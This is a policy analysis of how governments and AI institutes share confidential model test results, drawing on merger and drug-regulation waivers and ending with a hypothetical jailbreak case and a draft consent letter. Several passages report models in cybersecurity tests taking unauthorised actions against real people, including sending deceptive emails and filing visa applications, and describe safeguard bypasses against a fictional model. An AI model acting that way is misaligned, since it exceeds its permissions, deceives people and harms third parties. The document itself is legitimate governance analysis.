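Merging companies usually sign waivers. In a 2019 survey of competition authorities, 21% of those that answered the question reported difficulty getting waivers, according to OECD/ICN (2021), a joint report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the International Competition Network. In the equivalent 2012 survey, over a third of the authorities with experience of waivers reported difficulties. The figures cover all kinds of competition cases, not just mergers, and the two surveys did not reach exactly the same authorities.

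The survey's figures also come from the authorities, not the companies. Of the 43 authorities that could use waivers in 2019, 25 actively sought them and 12 did not. An authority that doesn't ask for waivers is unlikely to hear many refusals. The 79% figure is not an acceptance rate, because the survey did not count how many companies had signed or refused.

Merging companies have a stronger reason to cooperate than most drug companies, because a merger is a single transaction that any one of several authorities might be able to stop. In June 2023 the UK's CMA cleared Amazon's purchase of the robot vacuum maker iRobot. Amazon abandoned the deal the following January because it saw no way to get EU approval (García Pabón and Hogg, 2024, *Challenges and sources of divergence in cross-border merger review*). By contrast, Omeros can sell Yartemlea in the United States whatever EMA decides. A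 merging company therefore has less to gain from keeping one authority's doubts from another, and it often has to wait for the slowest authority anyway.

In ICN's *Practical Aspects of International Cooperation in Merger Cases* (2013), slides from an online seminar, the American lawyer Joseph Krauss listed the benefits for merging companies as a quicker review, lower costs, and more consistent decisions and remedies. Remedies are changes that an authority requires before it will approve a merger, such as selling part of the business. British officials described using a waiver when the chemicals company Ecolab wanted to buy Permian Mud. The companies signed it fairly early. The British authority was doing a short initial review, while the American one was doing an in-depth investigation and had many more documents. The waiver let British officials discuss the companies' internal documents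 with the Americans and confirm that American remedies would change a part of the deal they were worried about.

The same exchange could have hurt Ecolab if the American documents had contained something damaging that the British review would otherwise have missed. José Alexandre Buaiz Neto, a Brazilian lawyer at the seminar, listed "excessive" analysis and delay among companies' concerns. Krauss mentioned leaks to competitors, an authority's record of keeping secrets, and the risk that privileged documents shown to one authority would lose their legal protection elsewhere.

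A confidentiality law doesn't settle such worries. Fidelis and O'Brien's *Confidentiality During Competition Investigations* compares two surveys from 2014. In one, all the responding agencies, from 37 jurisdictions, said their competition law protected confidential information, and 92% had procedures for protecting it. In the other, which had 94 responses from practitioners in 32 jurisdictions, 76% said that third parties were told before an authority disclosed their confidential information. But agencies often made an exception for disclosures to other government investigators, so a company might not hear about the kind of sharing that a waiver covers.

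A company may also refuse because it wants to tell different authorities different things. García Pabón and Hogg point out that merging companies can choose where to file first and what to send to each authority, then use the differences in negotiations. A waiver makes this harder. Buaiz Neto's list of concerns includes the "alignment of arguments", which might only mean the work of keeping several teams of lawyers consistent. An authority can't easily tell whether a company is refusing because it is short of time or because it has given inconsistent accounts.

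American antitrust authorities promise that refusing a waiver will not prejudice the outcome of an investigation, though a refusal may cause delay and make inconsistent decisions more likely. The promise should discourage officials from treating every refusal as a bad sign. These authorities also depend less on waivers than drug regulators do. If a company refuses, they can still tell foreign colleagues whether they have opened an investigation and what they think of the merger's likely effects, provided they don't reveal the company's confidential information. ICN's *Merger Cooperation and Information Exchange* (2019) also says that authorities can cooperate usefully without waivers.

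### Why cartel informants share less

Companies are less willing to sign waivers when an authority is investigating them for breaking the law. Mondaq's *US Antitrust Agencies Issue Revised Model Waiver of Confidentiality for Mergers* explains that waivers are more common in merger cases because the companies want permission, whereas a company under investigation may not want to help several authorities find it liable. Authorities told OECD/ICN about three difficulties with waivers: targets of investigations refusing to sign, disputes over scope, and a lack of time to negotiate.

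Cartel informants have mixed incentives. A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers, and many authorities offer leniency to a member that confesses and provides evidence. The informant wants the authority to succeed, or at least to honour the deal. But ICN guidance from 2020, quoted by OECD/ICN, warns that disclosure could expose the informant to lawsuits from customers, retaliation from other members, and investigations in countries where it hasn't applied for leniency.

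An informant can reduce these risks by limiting its waiver. For example, a paint maker might have confessed to price fixing in Canada and Australia but not in Brazil. It could let the Canadian and Australian authorities compare its evidence and plan same-day searches of the other cartel members' offices, but refuse to let either discuss the evidence with Brazil's authority. By the rule that applied to Harrow Lane, the company can gain from sharing between the first two authorities, because they already know what it did. Sharing with Brazil would bring little benefit and could lead to a large fine.

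Authorities have reason to accept such limits. If they insisted on sharing everything, some cartel members might never confess, leaving less evidence to share. Some authorities told OECD/ICN that they couldn't exchange certain confidential information, such as a leniency applicant's, even with a waiver.

In the 2019 survey, 67% of authorities had obtained waivers and shared business information with another authority in merger cases, 51% in cartel cases and 33% in cases about a single company's conduct, such as a dominant firm shutting out its rivals. This order would fit companies granting waivers when they have something to gain, since a dominant firm has no leniency deal to protect. But authorities may have had fewer international cases about a single company's conduct, and the survey doesn't separate the two explanations.

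A drug company that wants approval in a second country has much the same incentive to sign a waiver as a merging company. One that FDA is investigating for fraud is more like a cartel member that hasn't confessed, so FDA's power to share confidential files without consent on public-health grounds matters most in such cases.

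## 2023 to 2026: what AI developers have agreed governments may share

AI developers have no public equivalent of the standard waivers that the British and American competition authorities publish for merging companies to sign. Since 2023, the leading developers have let AI institutes test their models before release and have signed agreements with the British and American governments. The published agreements have no clause on passing test results to another government, but the agreements most likely to have one are not public.

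### What the developers have signed

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced memoranda with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the memoranda would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, but doesn't include their text. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies "in close collaboration with" its British counterpart. It could hardly do that without discussing some results, so both companies probably expected British officials to learn something about the tests.

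CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Evaluators from other parts of the American government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The agreements also "support information-sharing", which the announcement connects with improving products and informing the government, but it doesn't mention foreign governments.

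The British government has published three memoranda in full. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed on 13 February, continues a research collaboration between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July and raises the possibility of a "technical information sharing programme". The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in December. It lasts 36 months and promises the institute "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models. It also requires both sides to follow privacy law when they share data, but privacy law protects individuals, not trade secrets.

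All three are voluntary and not legally binding. Much of their text is about public services, science and investment, and none covers the confidentiality or publication of test results. But each leaves room for separate binding agreements, and a company that hands over an unreleased model has probably insisted on one. The AI Security Institute also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which covers shared data and joint publications, according to the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, reported in 2026 that the institute had reached agreements on testing before release with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but did not report their terms.

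| Agreement | Date | Is the text public? | What is known about sharing results with another government |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute with Anthropic and OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Only an announcement | Planned to work with the UK institute on feedback |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Only an announcement | Nothing |
| UK with Anthropic | February 2025 | Yes | No clause |
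| UK with OpenAI | July 2025 | Yes | No clause |
| UK with Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Yes | No clause |
| UK institute's terms for testing before release | Various | No | Unknown |

The rules companies set for outside testers give some idea of what the missing terms might contain. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared these rules in 2025. Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI's testers worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed the company's approval to publish their findings. Anthropic and xAI let testers publish after a company review, which could lead to redactions. After a model's release, OpenAI let independent testers of the public version publish without its approval.

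CAISI and the UK institute both tested GPT-5. If they signed the same non-disclosure agreement as the private firms, neither could have sent its early results to the other without OpenAI's permission. But governments may have negotiated better terms. A company might also well refuse to let an institute publish its results but allow it to share them in confidence with one other government.

China has a similar arrangement. The developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked on safety evaluations with a research academy under China's industry ministry. Z.ai lets evaluators publish without its approval after a model is released. Its reply does not cover what the academy may share with the ministry or another country.

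### British results in Washington

The clearest case of one institute sharing its results with another dates from June 2024. Alder reported for the news site FedScoop, citing Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that the UK institute tested the model before release and gave the results to the American institute.

This was onward sharing in the full sense. The American institute did not announce its agreement with Anthropic until late August, so it seems to have received results on a model it had no arrangement of its own to test. As far as outsiders can tell, the legal basis was a memorandum that the two governments had signed that April. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* said that the institutes would share information, cooperate closely and exchange staff.

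Anthropic evidently knew about the transfer and was happy to publicize it, which suggests it consented. It may have signed something like a waiver, agreed by email, or accepted a clause in its contract with the British that allowed sharing with allies. It is unclear whether the Americans received full test transcripts or a short summary. A single transfer that suited the company is weak evidence of what would happen if the results were embarrassing.

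The joint tests later that year worked differently. The two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. They published a report on the Claude model on 19 November and one on o1 on 18 December. Both reports covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the Claude report also covered how well the model's safeguards held up.

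By then both companies had agreements with the American institute and were also letting the British one test their models, so each institute could run its own tests and compare results with the other. This made the arrangement more like the eSTAR pilot, in which device companies sent the same file to two regulators, than a transfer under a waiver. Unlike the eSTAR regulators, the institutes also published their findings together. The companies must have known about the joint work, and the August announcement had given them good reason to expect it. Neither institute has published a letter of consent, or a list of what it gave the other beyond the public report.

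### Separate tests since 2025

Both institutes have continued to test models from the same companies. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with both institutes in autumn 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute calls this work "voluntary collaborations" in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The two institutes tested GPT-5 in much the same areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and safeguards. They may have coordinated to avoid wasting effort, but no one has publicly confirmed that either gave the other its unpublished results.

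Other governments can often simply read what the UK institute publishes. When Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, the institute was the only body outside the United States to get access, according to CEPA. Within a week it published an evaluation, warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. In summer 2026 the institute disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, including sending deceptive emails. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

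Governments can share whatever is in a published report without a waiver. Publication doesn't help with what the institute leaves out, such as the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard, or with findings from the weeks before a company has decided whether to release a model. A foreign government preparing for a release would probably find this unpublished information the most useful.

Two newer agreements between governments might cover such material. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes an agreement with the UK to share information about "emerging AI capabilities and risks" and good testing practice, signed while Australia was still setting up its own institute. In October, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced similar exchanges with Canada and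 plans to explore coordinated evaluations. Information on risks could mean test results for a named, unreleased model, or it could mean a briefing on general trends, which governments could share without any developer's permission.

### When Washington objected

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico reported it, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

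Anthropic seems to have complied. It had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying it was coordinating with the American government on wider access for "domestic and international partners". On 22 September it released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

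On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction, so developers could again give the UK institute early access. Neither the companies nor the administration immediately confirmed this to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times ran as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The request concerned access to models, and no report says it covered results. But a government that fears an ally will learn too early how a model attacks computer networks would object to sharing a detailed report on those attacks for much the same reason. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill. A developer's own government can therefore stop it from sharing even when it is willing, and the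 institute would have no legal recourse.

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, was more optimistic. He told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the American government was "very robust", because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network, and that he could even imagine warnings going to China about a model that might help build a biological weapon. The quick reversal in October gives his optimism some support, but the events of September showed that access could disappear within weeks without any change in what the companies had signed.

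### What the international network exchanges

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, says the network has refocused on the science of testing. The UK is coordinating the network this year.

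Its members mostly exchange methods. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state what a test is for, report each test separately, include estimates of uncertainty, and check transcripts for faults. In Seoul in summer 2026 they completed their first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, and getting a model to perform at its best. Members also wrote papers on particular problems, including one by the Singaporean institute on testing a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. Members don't need a developer's consent to share any of this, because it doesn't concern a particular company's secrets.

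The network has also run joint tests. In its first exercise, in November 2024, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could already download. Each institute could run its own copy, so a disagreement between two institutes' results would reveal a difference in method but nothing confidential about Meta. Such exercises are useful practice for comparing results on an unreleased model, but they are not evidence that any member may share such results with the other nine.

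| What institutes exchange | Does it involve a developer's confidential information? | Public examples |
|---|---|---|
| Testing methods and guidance | No | The network's 2026 guidance |
| Results on models anyone can download | No | The network's 2024 test of Llama 3.1 |
| Results on unreleased models | Yes | British results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the joint tests later that year |

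In February the members were still undecided about what evaluators should disclose even about their methods, because a full description can help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. Canada's institute addressed this in a paper for the Seoul meeting. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the paper's answer as openness about a test's purpose and method, combined with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would withhold test questions about weapons and cyberattacks, and details of how they bypassed a model's safeguards.

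Those details are often the government's secrets rather than the developer's. The UK's AI Security Institute writes many of its own tests, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that planning them often requires highly sensitive information about routes to harm and the people who might follow them. Suppose the institute finds that a model can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. Its full report would reveal both a weakness in the company's product and which questions British experts consider dangerous. Even if the company consented to sharing the report with Japan, the British government might still refuse. FDA reviewers, by contrast, add little sensitive information of their own to a drug file, apart from their opinions.

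### What the law adds

The testing agreements are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes how an institute shares results can stop supplying models. Laws that require developers to provide information can remove that option. In the EU, the same law also determines whether authorities may send the information abroad.

| Rule | Is it binding on developers? | Does sharing confidential information with a foreign authority need the developer's consent? |
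|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Yes | No |
| EU code of practice | Only on those that sign | It leaves exchanges between authorities to Article 78 |
| American framework for testing before release | No | Unknown, since the text is not public |
| American incident reporting | Declared mandatory, with no known penalties | Unknown |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes | Its list of recipients for incident reports has no foreign authorities |

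Article 78 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect confidential information they obtain under the Act, including trade secrets and source code. It also lets them exchange such information with regulators outside the EU when necessary, without giving the developer a veto. They must first have a confidentiality arrangement with the foreign regulator that guarantees adequate protection, and must respect relevant international and trade agreements.

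Article 78 gives European officials more freedom than FDA's 1993 rule gave American ones. Unlike that rule, it has no stricter category for manufacturing secrets, so in principle it could cover a description of how a developer trained its model. But it permits exchanges without requiring them, and officials cannot use it until the EU has a suitable arrangement with the country concerned. No such arrangement with the British or American institute appears to be public.

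The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers that sign must have independent evaluators assess their riskiest models, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must follow strict confidentiality protocols, but once a developer has reported the results to the Commission, Article 78 governs who else may see them.

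American federal rules are harder to describe because the government has kept the main one private. In June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order telling officials to design a framework for reviewing the most capable models. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "trusted partners", whom the government and developer choose together. The order also calls for classified tests of models' cyber abilities and rules out using its provisions to create a compulsory licence.

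Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accepted the resulting framework at a White House meeting in August, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Nolan reports that submitted models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and that neither the thresholds nor the list of trusted partners is public. A foreign institute might be on that list, but outsiders can't tell. If the government classifies a result, the developer's consent wouldn't be enough to share it with the UK, because officials would also have to clear it for release to a foreign government.

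OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia then signed a White House accord on 29 September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord is also voluntary and concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

For unclassified results, an older law, the Trade Secrets Act, probably matters more. FDA staff can be imprisoned under it for improper disclosures, and it applies to federal employees in general, including CAISI's. It prohibits them from disclosing business secrets unless another law authorises the disclosure. FDA has a detailed regulation that authorises some sharing with foreign governments, but CAISI does not appear to have one. A CAISI official who wanted to send a developer's confidential information to the UK institute would be much safer with the developer's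 written permission, regardless of what is in the memorandum between the two governments.

Incident reporting has become less voluntary. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force declared that companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. The statement set out no penalties or means of enforcement, according to an Axios report cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The declaration followed Anthropic's admission that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. A similar incident could as easily involve a foreign government's website, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether American officials would share the company's report with that government, or ask the company first.

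California and New York have both passed laws on the most advanced AI models, the law firm Pillsbury noted in June. A draft federal bill at the time would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws. California's 2025 law requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and exempts those reports from public records requests. State officials may forward the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies without the developer's consent, but must weigh the risk to trade secrets and security. The British or Canadian government would have to get a report another way, most simply by asking the developer.

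### The cryptography findings

Developers also give governments sensitive findings from their own research. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

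Both companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. The government had mentioned the discoveries three days earlier in an announcement that called for a faster move to the newer standards.

The findings could matter to any country whose banks or ministries use the affected cryptography, but the statement mentions no government except the American one. The companies may have told other governments privately, or the US government may have told its allies, with or without asking the companies. The statement also doesn't describe any terms on which the US government received the findings, so it isn't evidence that the companies gave or withheld consent to passing them on.

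## What the medicines record implies for AI developers' consent

Drug companies sign waivers mainly because they want something from the regulator that will read the file. AI developers usually want much less from a foreign government, so the medicines record probably makes their consent look easier to get than it would be. No AI institute has published its experience with waiver letters, so predictions about how developers would react to them are inferences from medicines, medical devices and mergers.

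### How AI test results differ from a drug file

Harrow Lane, the hypothetical maker of the lung cancer tablet, can't sell it in Canada until Health Canada approves it, so a faster review is worth a lot of money to the company. An AI developer can usually release a new model in Canada without waiting for Canada's AI institute to see any test results. Under the decision rule that applied to Harrow Lane, the developer therefore has little to gain from sharing those results and much to lose.

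Companies would prefer some harmonisation between AI institutes, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), and a developer that lets Canada read British results might avoid a second round of tests. But while testing is voluntary, it can also avoid those tests by refusing them. A government could make consent more valuable, for example by refusing to buy a model for its own departments until its institute had read the results. This is an inference from the shared device audits, which many companies joined when Canada made them a condition of selling there.

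Ownership of evaluation results is also less clear, because the institute produces them, not the developer. A developer can hardly claim to own the finding that its model helped a tester break into a network. But the institute's report may reveal how an unreleased model or its safeguards work. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Araujo, Fort and Guest warned that companies might not want sensitive model data to move freely between countries. An institute can often leave these details out of the version it sends abroad. This is harder for the FDA, because a reviewer who doubts a manufacturing process can't explain the doubt without describing the process.

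Models also change much faster than drugs. FDA and EMA took an average of 163 days to give joint scientific advice in the cases they timed, and a developer might replace a model altogether in that time. The developer may also change the model's safeguards repeatedly in the few weeks before release, so a letter that took a month to negotiate could cover a version that is never used.

A leaked drug file mostly helps the company's competitors, but a leaked account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards could help anyone who wants to misuse the model. The public may then suffer more than the developer, so the developer's consent doesn't settle whether sharing the account is wise. Unlike a drug company whose manufacturing process has leaked, a developer can often limit the harm by fixing the weakness, although the same method may still work on other models.

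Finally, the developer's own government may object. The White House's request in September 2026 kept new American models from the UK institute for 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. Earlier that year, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan, the American government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The published record contains no comparable government objection to a drug company's waiver.

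### Proposals for sharing, withholding and deciding case by case

When the international network of AI institutes first met in November 2024, its members committed to share results from their own evaluations "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, tried to work out what that should mean for the British and American institutes, which have more direct access to leading developers than the other members.

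For any information that would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it includes a company's proprietary information or potentially sensitive research, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it by default. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

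| Thurnherr's recommendation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Test results once the model is out, detailed test methods, preliminary research, forecasts of risks and capabilities |
| Withhold from the network | Test results before the model is out, access to unreleased models, model weights and other proprietary details, reports of cyber incidents at developers |

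The same test result therefore moves from "withhold" to "decide case by case" on the day the developer releases the model. Thurnherr reasons that a leak before release could give valuable information to the developer's competitors or to rival countries. The developer might tell the institute less next time, and an institute without legal powers couldn't make it cooperate. Leaked results could also point hostile groups towards research they would not have thought promising. Thurnherr weighs these risks against the benefits of sharing, which could help institutes agree on how dangerous current models are, avoid repeating each other's work, and earn other governments' trust.

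The concern about developers is reasonable, but Thurnherr leaves officials to guess how a developer would react when they could ask. A signed waiver would mostly remove the risk of losing the developer's trust, though not the risk of a leak. If officials wait until release, people in other countries may already be using the model, a drawback Thurnherr doesn't discuss. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and that the advice might change if institutes gained the power to demand information.

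Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) had already noticed much the same problem in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They wanted institutes to share some results so that those without access to models would still understand the risks, but they warned that companies might be less willing to agree to tests if more governments would see the results. They suggested that the network develop secure channels like those that national financial intelligence units use to exchange information. They thought methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only between institutes whose countries already exchange intelligence.

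Canada's institute was more open in 2026. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, hosted by Canada's industry department (ISED), distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. It proposes that evaluators tell the public enough to understand a result, but says they could describe how they defeated a model's safeguards to the developer or to members of the international network. Thurnherr proposes that the institutes decide case by case whether to share such methods, and that they withhold results on unreleased models from the network. The Canadian paper doesn't distinguish between tests before and after release. Its reasons for withholding information are the risks of misuse and of developers training models on the test questions. It doesn't mention trade secrets or consent.

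Who receives a result matters too. *Looking ahead*, a proposal for cooperation between the UK institute and the EU's AI Office, recommends coordinating some parts of testing and communicating regularly about incidents, but staying separate where confidentiality requires it. It also notes that the AI Office is a regulator and that the UK institute handles companies' proprietary information. A developer might let another group of testers read a result but refuse to send it to an office that could use it to enforce the law.

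It is hard to tell how closely institutes follow any of this advice. In *Collaboration on the safety of AI*, the UK government's memorandum with the United States, the two countries' institutes said they intended to share information across all their activities, subject to national law. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says British test findings feed into discussions with "international counterparts", but doesn't name them or give the level of detail. According to the blog of AISI, the UK institute, it published a joint assessment with its American counterpart in July 2026 of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. This shows the two still work together on some tests, but a test of a Chinese model is little evidence of what American developers have agreed to.

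Other governments seem interested. After the UK institute tested Claude Mythos in April 2026, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from its work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In the United States, CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, and critics worry that the government could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. If that happened, a foreign government would need the underlying data as well as the conclusions.

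### Four designs for consent

The waivers and rules for medicines and devices suggest four ways to share AI test results. A developer could sign a consent letter for each model, as companies do for cancer drugs. It could give standing consent for all its models, as FDA's template for HIV drugs allows for products in one programme. It could accept sharing as a condition of joining a testing scheme, as device makers do when they hire an auditor. Or an institute could share results without consent in defined emergencies, much as FDA can on public-health grounds.

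| Design | Who can block sharing? | Likely speed | What could make developers stop cooperating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter for each model | The developer, every time | Days to weeks | Repeated paperwork, or pressure to sign |
| Standing consent | The developer, by not signing, by withdrawing or by excluding a model | Hours to days | A transfer it had not expected when it signed |
| Term of a testing scheme | No developer can block a single result, but it can stay out of the scheme | The same day | Too many recipients, or new members it distrusts |
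| Emergency sharing | The officials who decide whether there is an emergency | Hours, once they decide | Officials using the power when there is no real emergency |

The table is based on inference, and its speeds are rough guesses. The developer's home government could also interfere with any of the designs by asking the developer to refuse consent or to keep its models from foreign testers.

Schemes that make consent to sharing a condition of joining have had mixed uptake. Thousands of device factories joined the audit programme, but FDA and EMA received only 37 requests for joint scientific advice in five years, probably because companies needed the audit to sell most devices in Canada but could do without joint advice. AI developers can release a model without joining any testing scheme, so unless governments made the tests compulsory, a scheme with broad sharing would probably attract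 fewer developers than one that let them choose who receives their results.

Standing consent has a weaker record. FDA wanted it from the drug industry in 1999 and apparently never got it. AI developers might accept it more readily, because they deal with only a few institutes and release models often. But they might be wary of agreeing to share results on models they haven't built yet, especially since each may have more dangerous abilities than the last.

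Under any of the designs, developers may worry about the testers' security. After models in its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations, the UK institute changed its security arrangements and said more work remained. A developer that already doubted one institute's security would worry more if ten institutes were involved.

### A weakness in an unreleased model

Suppose a fictional American developer, Pellworth, plans to release a model called Corvane 3 on 30 June. On 1 June the UK institute finds a way to word requests that gets past the model's safeguards in 45 of 50 attempts. The model then helps the testers break into a simulated control system for a water plant. Pellworth starts working on a fix. On 4 June Canada's institute, which knows that the UK institute is testing the model, asks for the result so that it can warn Canadian water companies.

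For a warning to be useful, Canada needs to know what the model can do and which systems are at risk. It needs the exact wording of the requests only if it wants to check the fix itself, and that wording is also what an attacker would most want.

If Pellworth must sign a consent letter for each model, the UK institute passes Canada's request to the company on 4 June. Pellworth's engineers want to finish the repair before anyone else hears about the weakness, and its lawyers want to know how Canada will protect the information. On 16 June Pellworth agrees to let the institute share the findings but not the wording. Two days later it gives the institute a repaired version. If the letter names only the version that failed, the institute can't tell Canada whether the repair worked until Pellworth signs another letter. If Pellworth had refused to sign, Canada would probably have learned nothing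 before the release.

Pellworth gave standing consent in a letter it signed in January, which covers all its models and gives it three days to object to any transfer. The UK institute tells Pellworth about Canada's request on 4 June and can send the findings on 7 June if Pellworth hasn't objected. Pellworth can object, but it will have to deal with the same institute when it submits its next model.

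Suppose a testing scheme makes sharing a term of taking part. It has ten members, like the international network, and all of them can read the findings on 2 June. Canada doesn't need to ask for them, but eight other foreign institutes also learn about a weakness that Pellworth may need weeks to repair. If each of the nine recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking the findings, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8.6%. Pellworth can't stop the sharing, though it can keep its next model out of the scheme.

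Emergency sharing probably gives Canada nothing on 4 June, because the public can't use Corvane 3 yet and Pellworth is repairing it. If Pellworth announces on 28 June that it will release the model unrepaired, British officials could reasonably call that an emergency and send the findings the same day. Canada would then have two days to warn the water companies. The officials should act sooner if the model attacks a real Canadian company during a test, because Canada would need to respond whatever Pellworth wanted.

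An emergency rule could even cover a rival government, such as China's. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. Sharing a short warning that a model can attack water plants would probably pose less of each risk than sharing the requests that made it do so.

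Standing consent with a short period for objections works best for Canada in this example, if Pellworth will sign it. Emergency sharing is a useful addition but too slow to replace consent when a developer is cooperating and the danger is still a few weeks away.

### Main terms of a possible letter

The terms below are a proposal and do not summarize any existing AI agreement. The letter covers one model and all its versions, but Pellworth could make it a standing consent by naming all the models it submits for testing.

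| Term | Possible content | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Corvane 3 and every version that the UK institute tests until 90 days after release | Inference: a new letter for each version would take too long |
| Recipients | Named officials at Canada's AI institute | WHO's procedures for sharing drug assessments |
| Purpose | Assessing and reducing risks to people in Canada, and never helping a competing developer | FDA's template, with a narrower purpose |
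| Detail | What the model did, how often, which systems are at risk and whether the repair works; exact prompts and transcripts only with separate consent | Inference from Thurnherr's and Canada's proposals |
| Onward sharing | None without written consent, except that Canada may warn organisations at risk without naming the model or describing the method | The Australia–Fiji letter, with an added exception |
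| Expiry | One year after release | Inference: FDA's template has no expiry date |
| Withdrawal | Pellworth may stop further transfers at any time; Canada destroys its copies within 30 days unless it still needs them to deal with a danger | WHO's procedures, with an added exception |
| Breach | Canada tells Pellworth and the UK institute within a day who received the information, and the institute suspends sharing | FDA's staff guide, except that Pellworth learns the recipient's identity |

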